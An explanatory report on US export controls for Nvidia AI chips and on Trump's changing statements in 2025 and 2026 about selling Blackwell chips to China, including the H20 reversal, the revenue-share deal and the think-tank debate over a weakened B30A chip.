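# Trump's changing statements on selling Nvidia Blackwell chips to China

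## The chips, the export rules and the H20 reversal of 2025

In August 2025 President Donald Trump said he might let Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell China a weakened version of Blackwell, the family of AI chips it announced in 2024. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump said they had not discussed Blackwell. Within days he and his officials said it was not for sale to China. A year later Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", as ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reported on 19 November. By 30 November he had ruled out such sales again, according to the Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026).

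None of these remarks by itself changed what Nvidia could legally ship. That depends on export rules, which the US Commerce Department bases largely on a chip's measured computing power. The department had already reversed itself once in 2025, over a much weaker Nvidia chip called the H20. That episode is an early example of the gap between a statement from Washington and the delivery of chips to China.

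### What the chips do, and how they rank

Most of an AI chip's work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, an enormous number of times. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. This takes more calculations than any single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers link thousands of chips together. A chip's value to them depends on how fast it can calculate, fetch data from its own memory, and exchange data with the chips next to it.

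Washington wants to keep such chips from China for military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and applies export rules, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said China wants the chips to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks it failed. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) summarised his long-standing complaint that the controls encourage Chinese firms to build their own chips and freeze American companies out of the market.

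The H20 is the weakest of the Nvidia chips discussed here. It belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia made it for Chinese customers by cutting down the H100, the main Hopper chip, to meet the 2023 US export limits. The H200, the strongest Hopper chip, calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The US government barred H200 sales to China until Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow them. The B200, a Blackwell chip, calculates more than twice as fast as the H200.

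### How the export rules work

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They were based on a chip's calculating speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but kept most of their calculating speed. In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test, as the National Law Review explained, so calculating speed alone could now put a chip under control. It also added a measure called performance density, a chip's calculating power divided by its area. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that BIS added this measure because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip.

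The rules express calculating power as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each step as two operations. Data sheets normally count that way already, so in practice the result is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number processed. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that out. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

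The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example of a chip exactly at the threshold performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The H20 scores well below the threshold. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its 16-bit figure, 148 trillion, gives the same result (148 × 16). Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS counts only the ordinary rate, which is half as high.

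| Chip | Generation | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP relative to the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | 296 | 2,368 | about half |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 7.5 times |

A second, lower tier of control explains the H20's odd-looking specifications. It covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its density of 2.9, reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), is below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China under the 2023 rule without seeking permission.

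To export a chip above the thresholds, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship that product to a particular country or buyer. How close this requirement comes to a ban depends on the policy BIS follows when it reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the product, the buyer and the likely use without presuming an outcome. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China, Macau and the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the rules' list of places under a US arms embargo, and kept case-by-case review only for certain items. BIS can therefore allow or block sales by changing how it treats applications, without changing the 4,800 threshold.

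A president's remark does not change a licence requirement or authorise a shipment. If a chip needs a licence, Nvidia cannot ship it until BIS grants one or removes the requirement. BIS can also add a requirement without publishing a rule, by notifying a company directly. Because the president can tell the Commerce Department what to do, his remarks are decent evidence of what BIS may do next.

### The restriction of April 2025

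On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to the other D:5 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. Five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing American companies use to tell investors about important events. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the Commerce Department had also restricted the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, and equivalent products.

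The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, regardless of TPP. Officials told Nvidia they were acting because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

The H20's hardware is consistent with that reason. The chip has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed, but it reads from memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against the H200's 4.8, and has fast links to other chips. Those features matter to anyone combining thousands of chips into one machine, and the TPP test doesn't measure them. BIS had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion in October 2023, but the government brought it back for this class of chip eighteen months later.

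Nvidia could apply for licences, but in practice sales stopped and the company was left with unsold stock. On its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said that it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval for more than a year, that the chip had no market outside China, and that the new controls included no grace period for clearing inventory.

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a write-down of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments in the quarter ending 27 April. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Without the write-down, its adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. Nvidia expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the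 following quarter. That figure is the company's own estimate, not an entry in its accounts like the write-down, and Nvidia had no reason to guess low because it was arguing against the rule.

### The reversal of July 2025

Huang used the May results to argue publicly against the restriction. He said China already had AI, and the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American technology. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* reported both this argument and his accompanying praise for the president. In July Huang made his case to Trump and other policymakers in Washington, then flew to Beijing.

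Late on Monday 14 July, while Huang was there, Nvidia announced in a company post that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Fortune (2025) reported the next morning that Huang had repeated this on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The first public word of the change therefore came from the company that stood to gain from it, which had been promised licenses but was still applying for them.

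Over the following day or so, officials gave more than one reason for the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued, much as Huang had, that America should sell China enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lutnick also tied the decision to the trade talks over rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing, and in April 2025 it had begun requiring its own export licences for several of them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, likewise said the United States had used the H20 to bargain with China in their talks in Geneva and London.

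The timing fits the trade and lobbying explanations equally well. On 2 July, less than two weeks before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department lifted another recent restriction on China, a licence requirement for chip-design software, as S&P Global noted. That supports the trade explanation, while Huang's meeting with Trump the same month supports the lobbying one. Both could be true, since a government looking for something to trade away might well pick a restriction that a large American company was pressing it to drop. It is hard to tell from outside how much each mattered.

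Neither explanation addressed the reason the government had given in April. The H20's memory and links had not changed by July, so a supercomputer built from it would have been just as fast. Lutnick called the chip "fourth best" based on its general power, which had never been the objection. Members of Congress called on Trump to reconsider.

The government had agreed to approve applications but kept April's licence requirement in force, so Nvidia still had to wait for licences. Officials began reviewing applications in late July and granted licences for certain Chinese customers in August. Digital Pakistan dates the first of these to 8 August and cites two sources for another meeting between Huang and Trump. Officials also told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. On 27 August, more than six weeks after the promise, Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2026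 Earnings Call* (2025) that some customers now had licences but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. Its filing, quoted by Capital Brief, said that the licences had not yet brought in any revenue.

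## The August 2025 offer of a scaled-down Blackwell

On 11 August 2025, at a White House news conference about crime in Washington, Trump raised the idea of selling China a chip much stronger than the H20. The Commerce Department had only just begun granting H20 licences. The news conference began at 10:38 a.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *The President's News Conference* (2025), and the exchange on chips came more than an hour later, between questions about Russia.

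### What Trump said

CNN's rush transcript *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C* (2025) has the full exchange. When a reporter started to ask about the administration's agreement to send "advanced" Nvidia and AMD chips to China, Trump interrupted, "No, obsolete." He said China already had the H20 "in a different form, different name", and that the Chinese company Huawei had a similar chip.

Trump then brought up Blackwell himself. "The Blackwell is super-duper advanced. I wouldn't make a deal with that," he said, but immediately added that it was "possible" he would make a deal on a "somewhat enhanced, in a negative way, Blackwell". He described the reduction as "take 30 percent to 50 percent off of it". He said nobody else had the full chip or would have it for five years. He compared the idea to fighter jets, which he said the United States sometimes sells to other countries with "20 percent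 less" than its own.

Published versions of the remark differ slightly. The National (2025) quotes Trump as saying he might make a deal "if they enhanced it in a negative way", which states the condition more clearly. In both versions he refused to allow sales of the full Blackwell but was open to a weaker one.

Trump did not approve any Blackwell sales. He said he had "released them only from the H20" and that he thought Huang was coming to see him again about Blackwell. He did not specify a model, quantity or date, or say what Nvidia should reduce by 30% to 50%, which could have been calculating speed, memory or the links between chips. Any chip of roughly that power would have needed an export licence, and BIS was still reviewing such applications under a presumption of denial.

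"Obsolete" was a loose description of the H20, because the chip has fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that the H20 is better at inference than the H100, which the US government barred from China.

### The 15% share

Trump described the H20 decision as a sale. When Huang asked him to ease the restrictions, Trump replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). He asked for 20%, and Huang talked him down to 15%. The share applied to revenue, not profits as the reporter had said, a heavier charge because the companies would owe it before subtracting costs. AMD agreed to the same terms, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

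Lawyers doubted the arrangement from the start. BIS grants licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), several former officials cited that provision. One of them, Thea Kendler, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. The Constitution's Export Clause is a second obstacle: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

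Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argued that the revenue share broke the ban on licence fees and usurped Congress's power to tax, and that it might also violate the Export Clause. A lawful government fee roughly covers the cost of a service, whereas a percentage of revenue grows with the company's sales regardless of how much work BIS does on the application. Trump's remark about paying "us as a country something" supports this argument because he gave raising money as the purpose.

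The government's best defence on the Export Clause is that the H20 is made in Taiwan and ships from there. Some court decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods leaving the United States, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Dong works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, is more cautious. It covers the later 25% charge on the H200, which Trump imposed as an import tariff, and calls even that charge's legality debatable. It also found no court decision interpreting the ban on licence fees. The August arrangement involved no tariff, so it looks legally weaker than the H200 charge under the fee ban and perhaps stronger under the Export Clause.

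The companies that would pay have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if it lost the money. Dong thinks others could sue instead, such as rival chipmakers, cloud providers and American customers facing higher prices.

It is not clear that anyone ever paid the 15% share of revenue. On 12 August the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the details, and that the government might apply the same approach to other companies. Two weeks later Nvidia said in its quarterly filing, which Capital Brief quoted, that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, so it had no licensed revenue to share.

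AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. The government's 15% share would be roughly $58 million, but AMD's results do not show whether the government received that money.

### What 30% to 50% off would leave

If Trump meant calculating speed, Nvidia's own specifications are enough to work out the result. Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for a board of eight B200s on ordinary data, or 9,000 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 36,000 (9,000 × 4). The two ends of Trump's range are then:

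36,000 × 0.7 = 25,200

36,000 × 0.5 = 18,000

| Chip | TPP | Relative to the 4,800 threshold | Relative to the H20 | Relative to the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 with 30% off | 25,200 | 5.3 times | 10.6 times | 1.6 times |
| B200 with 50% off | 18,000 | 3.8 times | 7.6 times | 1.1 times |
| B30A, as reported | 27,000 to 30,000 | 5.6 to 6.3 times | 11 to 13 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |

A 50% cut would still leave a chip somewhat faster than the H200, which Nvidia could not sell to China at the time. To bring a B200 down to the threshold, Nvidia would have to remove about 87% of its computing power.

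News reports in 2025 used the name B30A for a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was proposing for China. It derives from the B300, a later and faster Blackwell chip. On 22 August, Huang said the decision on such a chip was up to the US government.

A B300 contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it about half the performance. The Institute for Progress gave the B30A's expected price as about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300.

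The Institute put the B30A's total processing performance (TPP) at 30,000, half its figure of 60,000 for the B300. Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip B300 board work out to 54,000 per chip, which would give the B30A a TPP of 27,000. The estimates differ mostly because the B300 has more than one version. Lockwood, a reference site on supercomputer hardware, lists one version at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and another at 15,000 trillion.

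Almost all of the B300's advantage over the B200 is in 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the standard B300 board is no faster than the B200 board, at about 4,500 trillion operations a second per chip. A B30A would therefore run at about 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 7.6 times the H20's rate, compared with the Institute's headline figure of "more than 12 times". How much a buyer gained would depend on how much of its work could use 4-bit numbers.

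The Institute also said the B30A would exceed the export threshold "by more than 18 times". That multiple is based on a lower threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips with a performance density of at least 5.92. The same performance estimate is about six times the main threshold of 4,800.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared Huang and Lutnick's view that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Much of that dependence comes from software, because developers write and tune their programs for one maker's chips and switching takes time and money. A Chinese company that builds on Nvidia will therefore probably buy Nvidia again. Each sale also takes a customer away from Huawei, which needs revenue and demanding users to improve its own chips.

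Nvidia had an obvious interest in this argument. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* that Huang saw China as a $50 billion opportunity. But people outside the chip industry made the argument too. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published four days after Trump's remarks, argued that depriving China of American-designed chips would push the country to build up its own industry and eventually weaken America's lead in AI.

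An opponent of the sales, writing in the Washington Examiner, listed two more arguments that supporters used. One was that Nvidia makes better chips for American customers, so selling weaker ones to China would not end the United States' lead. The other was that Chinese chips had already caught up, so the controls had failed. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the argument about dependence, because buyers with equally good chips at home would not need Nvidia's.

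Trump said Huawei could already match the H20 but that nobody would match Blackwell for five years. If so, selling Blackwell would make China far more dependent on American chips than selling the H20 would, but it would also give China far more computing power that it could not get elsewhere.

### The case against

Opponents, including former White House official Saif Khan, replied that the power of a single chip matters less than the combined power of many. A buyer limited to half-strength chips can link twice as many.

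The Institute for Progress tried to price this. It compared a cluster of B300s with a cluster of B30As that had the same total calculating speed and memory bandwidth. The B30A cluster would need twice as many chips and servers. From these assumptions the Institute estimated each cost as a multiple of the B300 cluster's, and weighted it by its usual share of the total:

- servers: 1.1 times the cost, with a weight of 71%
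- networking: 2 times the cost, with a weight of 19%
- energy: 0.8 times the cost, with a weight of 10%

(0.71 × 1.1) + (0.19 × 2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 1.24

The Chinese buyer would therefore pay 20 to 25% more for the same computing power, a gap the Institute thought state subsidies could easily cover. The estimate is rough because nobody had published prices or power figures for B30A servers, so the Institute inferred them from how H20 servers compare with H200 servers. Still, the B30A would have to cost far more than reported to change the conclusion much.

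The Institute then estimated how much new AI computing power each country would acquire in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s and that Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the chips that did not go to China, and that buyers in partner countries would get the rest. The results also depend on whether chipmakers could raise output to meet Chinese demand or would have to divert chips from other customers.

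| Scenario for 2026 | US lead if output can grow | US lead if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban, with 4% of US chips smuggled to China | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All US chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

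In its summary, the Institute compares the 31-fold lead under a ban with one of "less than 4x" with B30A sales. This overstates the effect of the decision, because the 31-fold figure assumes no smuggling. With the Institute's own estimate of smuggling, a ban gives a lead of about 11 times, so a fall from 11 to between 3 and 4 is the fairer comparison. The last row is the least likely, since it requires companies such as Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, to start selling them to China or build large data centres there. The ratios cover only chips acquired in one year. The Institute put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five times.

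Most of the variation in the table comes from how many chips China buys. Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same point about the H200 that December, arguing that what mattered most was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand or several million. Trump's "30 percent to 50 percent" limited the power of each chip but not the number sold. The administration could have kept most of the lead by licensing a small, fixed number of B30As. In October 2025, according to the Institute, a White House AI adviser said the administration would approve only less advanced chips such as the H20, in quantities that preserved America's advantage.

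The Institute also disputed the claim that Nvidia's sales would reduce Huawei's. It collected five estimates of Huawei's production for 2025, which ranged from the equivalent of 40,000 to 146,000 B300s, or 1% to 4% of American output. Export controls on chipmaking machines and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory kept production low. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a B30A sold in China adds to the country's supply without taking a customer from Huawei. The Institute expected Beijing to guarantee Huawei's sales in any case, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

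This is a strong reply for 2026, the last year the estimates cover. Supporters of selling were mostly worried about a longer period, in which Huawei learns to produce at scale because Chinese buyers have no other supplier. In response, the Institute proposed tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Huawei's production whether or not Nvidia sold to China. Whether that would work for a decade is much harder to estimate than next year's chip supply.

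### Beijing discourages the H20

The argument about dependence also holds only if China keeps buying. In August 2025, Chinese authorities began discouraging companies from buying the H20, just as Washington was granting licences for it. The Institute for Progress reported that by late October regulators had banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip.

The ostensible reason was to promote Chinese alternatives. If that was the real reason, Beijing agreed with Lutnick that buying American chips would make China dependent on them, and it was willing to go short of computing power to avoid that. American sellers cannot make China dependent on chips that its regulators keep out, though the regulators might have found a better chip harder to refuse.

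The Institute expected the restrictions to end soon or narrow, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. The restrictions may have lasted longer than it expected. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter ending 26 April 2026, and told investors it did not know whether China would allow imports of the H200.

The Institute also suggested that Beijing might be refusing the H20 to gain leverage in negotiating for the B30A in upcoming talks with Washington. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Busan five days after its analysis appeared. In early November, the US government ruled out selling the B30A.

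## The Busan meeting and the refusals of November 2025

### 29 and 30 October: Trump raises Blackwell, then drops it

Trump spoke about Blackwell again on 29 October 2025, the day before he met Xi. He was talking to reporters on a flight from Japan to Gyeongju, South Korea, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2025). One reporter asked whether he would agree with Xi to license more exports of Blackwells "or downgraded" chips.

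The start of Trump's answer is inaudible in the transcript, Rev's *Air Force One Press Gaggle 10/28/25* (2025), which uses the Washington date. He went on to call Blackwell a "super-duper chip" and "probably 10 years ahead of any other chip", twice the lead he had claimed in August. He said, "I think we may be talking about that with President Xi", but did not say which version he meant or whether he would offer it. When a reporter pointed out that China had been discouraging purchases, Trump said that China had "terminated the relationship with Nvidia".

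Investors took the remarks as a sign that Nvidia might be allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China. The remarks helped drive a rally that made Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion, Bloomberg's Hawkins reported in *Trump says Nvidia chip talks with Xi didn’t cover Blackwell*.

The Busan meeting on 30 October lasted an hour and 40 minutes. On the flight to Alaska afterwards, a reporter asked Trump about chips. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025) records his reply: "We did discuss chips." He said the Chinese would be talking to Nvidia and others "about taking chips", and that he had told Xi, "That's really between you and NVIDIA." He described the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee".

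The reporter then asked whether he would authorise exports of "the downgraded Blackwell chips". Trump answered, "Not the Blackwell. We're not talking about the Blackwell," and added that it "just came out yesterday". Nvidia had announced Blackwell in 2024. Trump could have been refusing to allow exports of the downgraded chips, or only explaining which chips he and Xi had discussed.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that "the Blackwell chips, of course, weren't discussed" and that the American side had concentrated on China's export controls on rare earths. This clarified what Trump meant about the meeting, but not whether he would license a scaled-down Blackwell. Greer also called Blackwell one of America's "crown jewels", which were "not really on the table". In July, by contrast, Bessent had said that the United States used the H20 as a bargaining chip.

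"Referee" understated the government's role, since Nvidia needs its permission for every shipment. The word fitted the H20 better than Blackwell, because Washington had already licensed some H20 sales and Beijing was holding them up. Greer said he expected China's investigations of American chipmakers, including Nvidia, "to go away" after the talks.

All public information about what the two presidents said on chips comes from the American side. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* reports that the account published by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi on the prospects for cooperation in AI but did not mention chips, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Trump. The first Chinese comments were also vaguer than Trump's on other subjects. The Associated Press's *Trump boasts after 'amazing' meeting with Xi* (Kurtenbach,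 2025) notes that they gave no details of the soybean purchases he had announced.

### The advisers' reported opposition

Greer's "of course" made it sound as if nobody had seriously considered offering Blackwell. But on 3 November the Wall Street Journal reported in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) that Trump had wanted to discuss Huang's request to allow Blackwell sales, and that his advisers talked him out of it shortly before the meeting.

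The newspaper named Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and Commerce Secretary Lutnick as opponents. Rubio and other top officials reportedly told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres, and that they would backfire on the United States. The government was already preparing other concessions in return for exports of rare-earth magnets. Faced with "nearly unified opposition", Trump left Blackwell out.

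The newspaper did not name its sources, who were current and former administration officials. People who won an argument have a reason to exaggerate their part in it, and nobody outside the administration can check what Rubio told the president. But the account fits what Trump and Greer said in public. On 29 October Trump said he might raise Blackwell, and a day later he said he had not, while Greer was calling it a crown jewel. The account is weakest on Trump's motive. He might have dropped the subject because his advisers objected, or because he could get what he wanted on rare earths without it. After the meeting he said China had agreed to delay its latest rare-earth controls for a year.

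Lutnick's opposition to selling Nvidia's best chip was consistent with his earlier defense of H20 sales, in which he described the H20 as the company's fourth-best chip.

At an Nvidia event in Washington that week, Huang said the company had not asked for permits to export Blackwell to China. That statement and the Journal's report that he made a "request" can both be true, because Huang could ask the president to change the policy without filing a licence application with BIS. There was little point in filing one while the policy was to presume denial.

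Members of Congress from both parties opposed giving China better chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that selling Blackwell to Chinese firms "would be akin (to) giving Iran weapons-grade uranium", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says Nvidia’s Blackwell AI chip not for ‘other people’* (2025). Critics in Washington feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and speed up its AI development. Reuters, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline, reported that the criticism extended to "any version" of Blackwell, which would include one with 30% to 50% less performance.

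### What the refusals covered

Between 31 October and 6 November, Trump, two of his officials and a news report addressed whether China could have Blackwell chips. They did not all mean the same version of the chip, and they differed on how long the answer would apply.

| Date | Who | Full Blackwell | Scaled-down Blackwell | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October (broadcast 2 November) | Trump, on *60 Minutes* | refused, as "the most advanced" | left open | no limit given |
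| 2 November | Trump, on Air Force One | refused by name | not mentioned | no limit given |
| 4 November | Bessent, on CNBC | possible later | not mentioned | perhaps "12 or 24 months" |
| 4 November | Leavitt, at the White House | refused by name | not mentioned | "at this time" |
| 6 November | The White House, as reported by The Information | not mentioned | refused | no limit reported |

Trump recorded the CBS interview at Mar-a-Lago on 31 October, the day after the Busan meeting (CBS News, *President Trump sits down with Norah O'Donnell on 60 Minutes*, 2025). CBS broadcast less than half of it two days later and posted the full 73 minutes online, according to Fortune (2025).

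In the longer version of the interview, transcribed in Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025), Norah O'Donnell asks Trump whether he will let Nvidia sell China its "most advanced" chips. He replies, "No. No. We won't do that." When she asks whether it is completely off the table, he says "we will let them deal with NVIDIA", though "not in terms of the most advanced". He says of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States." He argues that China would not necessarily win the AI race with them but would have "an equal advantage".

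Neither of them says "Blackwell" in this exchange. In November 2025 the phrase "most advanced" plainly covered the full Blackwell. It did not clearly cover the B30A, a deliberately weakened chip, and Reuters took Trump to be leaving open the possibility of selling a weakened chip. The phrase also left room for older chips, and it will no longer cover Blackwell once Nvidia sells something better. Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) reported that by 24 November Lutnick was saying Trump was weighing sales of advanced chips to China, while officials discussed the H200.

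Trump mentioned Blackwell by name on 2 November, while flying back to Washington from Florida. His remarks began at 6:13 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register, a little over an hour before the interview was due to air. He again said the new Blackwell was ten years ahead of all other chips. "But no, we don't give that chip to other people," he said. This was his firmest public refusal that week to sell the full Blackwell. He set no end date and, unlike in August, did not mention a weaker version.

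### Blackwell sales to other countries

Taken literally, Trump's claim that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips was wrong. On 31 October, the day he recorded the interview, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea. TechInformed reported that more than 50,000 were for the Ministry of Science and ICT, and that Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver Cloud would also deploy large numbers.

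The South Korean order is very large. The highest estimate the Institute for Progress collected for Huawei's total AI chip production in 2025 was equivalent to 146,000 B300s. The comparison is inexact because the South Korean total may include weaker Blackwell models.

On 3 November, the day after the broadcast, Microsoft said it would ship 60,000 Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates under "stringent" safeguards. The chips included the GB300, which combines the newer B300 Blackwell chips with a general-purpose Nvidia processor, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted the safeguards because the Emirates have close economic ties with China. He expected China to learn what it could about the technology from chips there, even if the Emirates never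 handed any over.

Reuters suggested that Trump might be planning tighter restrictions than officials had indicated. That would have reversed his July 2025 plan to expand AI exports to allies. He was more likely speaking loosely and had China in mind. Leavitt's statement on 4 November mentioned only China, but she used broader wording on 11 December, when she defended the H200 decision by saying the administration was making sure that Blackwell would "stay right here in America" (Yang, 2025, *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*).

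### 4 November: "at this time"

Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke first that day, on CNBC in the morning. He too called Blackwell the "crown jewel", but said "there may be a case down the road" for selling it to China once it was "2, 3, 4 down their chip stack in terms of efficacy", meaning once Nvidia had several better products. Flatley and Lowenkron (2025), in *Bessent suggests high-end Nvidia chips could go to China one day*, quoted his time frame: "I don't know whether it's 12 or 24 months."

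Bessent's guess, counted from the interview, put the date between November 2026 and November 2027. He was talking about the full Blackwell, since "crown jewel" would not describe a weakened chip. He made no promise, and said the timing depended on the pace of technology rather than negotiations.

A few hours later a reporter asked Leavitt about Blackwell at the White House briefing. "That's not something we're interested in selling to China at this time," she said, as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China*. *Nvidia’s Blackwell Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’* (Clifford, 2025) reported that she also said the president had made his position "very clear". The words "at this time" made her refusal softer than Trump's two days earlier, which had no time limit, and compatible with what Bessent had just said.

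Bill Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, told the Washington Examiner that Bessent's idea of selling China older chips would be a return to earlier American policy, which he called "the run-faster philosophy". As long as the United States stays ahead, its companies can sell their old products and use the money to develop new ones.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought Bessent was making the wrong comparison. In his view, Blackwell should be compared with the best chips Huawei can make in China in one or two years. If Blackwell is still much better by then, selling it gives China something it could not produce itself, even if Nvidia has newer chips.

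The two tests can give opposite answers. Nvidia can make Blackwell outdated by Bessent's standard by releasing better chips, even if Huawei makes no progress. If Blackwell was ten years ahead of every other chip, as Trump said, it would still be about eight years ahead after Bessent's 24 months, and Sobolik's test would rule out selling it. Ten years was probably a boast, but the tests would conflict in the same way for any lead longer than two years. Sobolik's test is better for limiting China's computing power, while Bessent's makes more sense if the aim is only to keep American companies a generation or two ahead.

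### 6 and 7 November: the B30A

None of these public statements clearly ruled out a scaled-down Blackwell. The technology news site The Information was the first to report such a refusal, on Thursday 6 November. Citing three people familiar with the matter, it said the White House had told other federal agencies that it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A to China, according to a Reuters summary carried by Business Recorder (2025). It also said that Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, and that buyers who linked enough of the chips together could train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The Institute for Progress and others had raised this last point as an objection to weakened chips in general.

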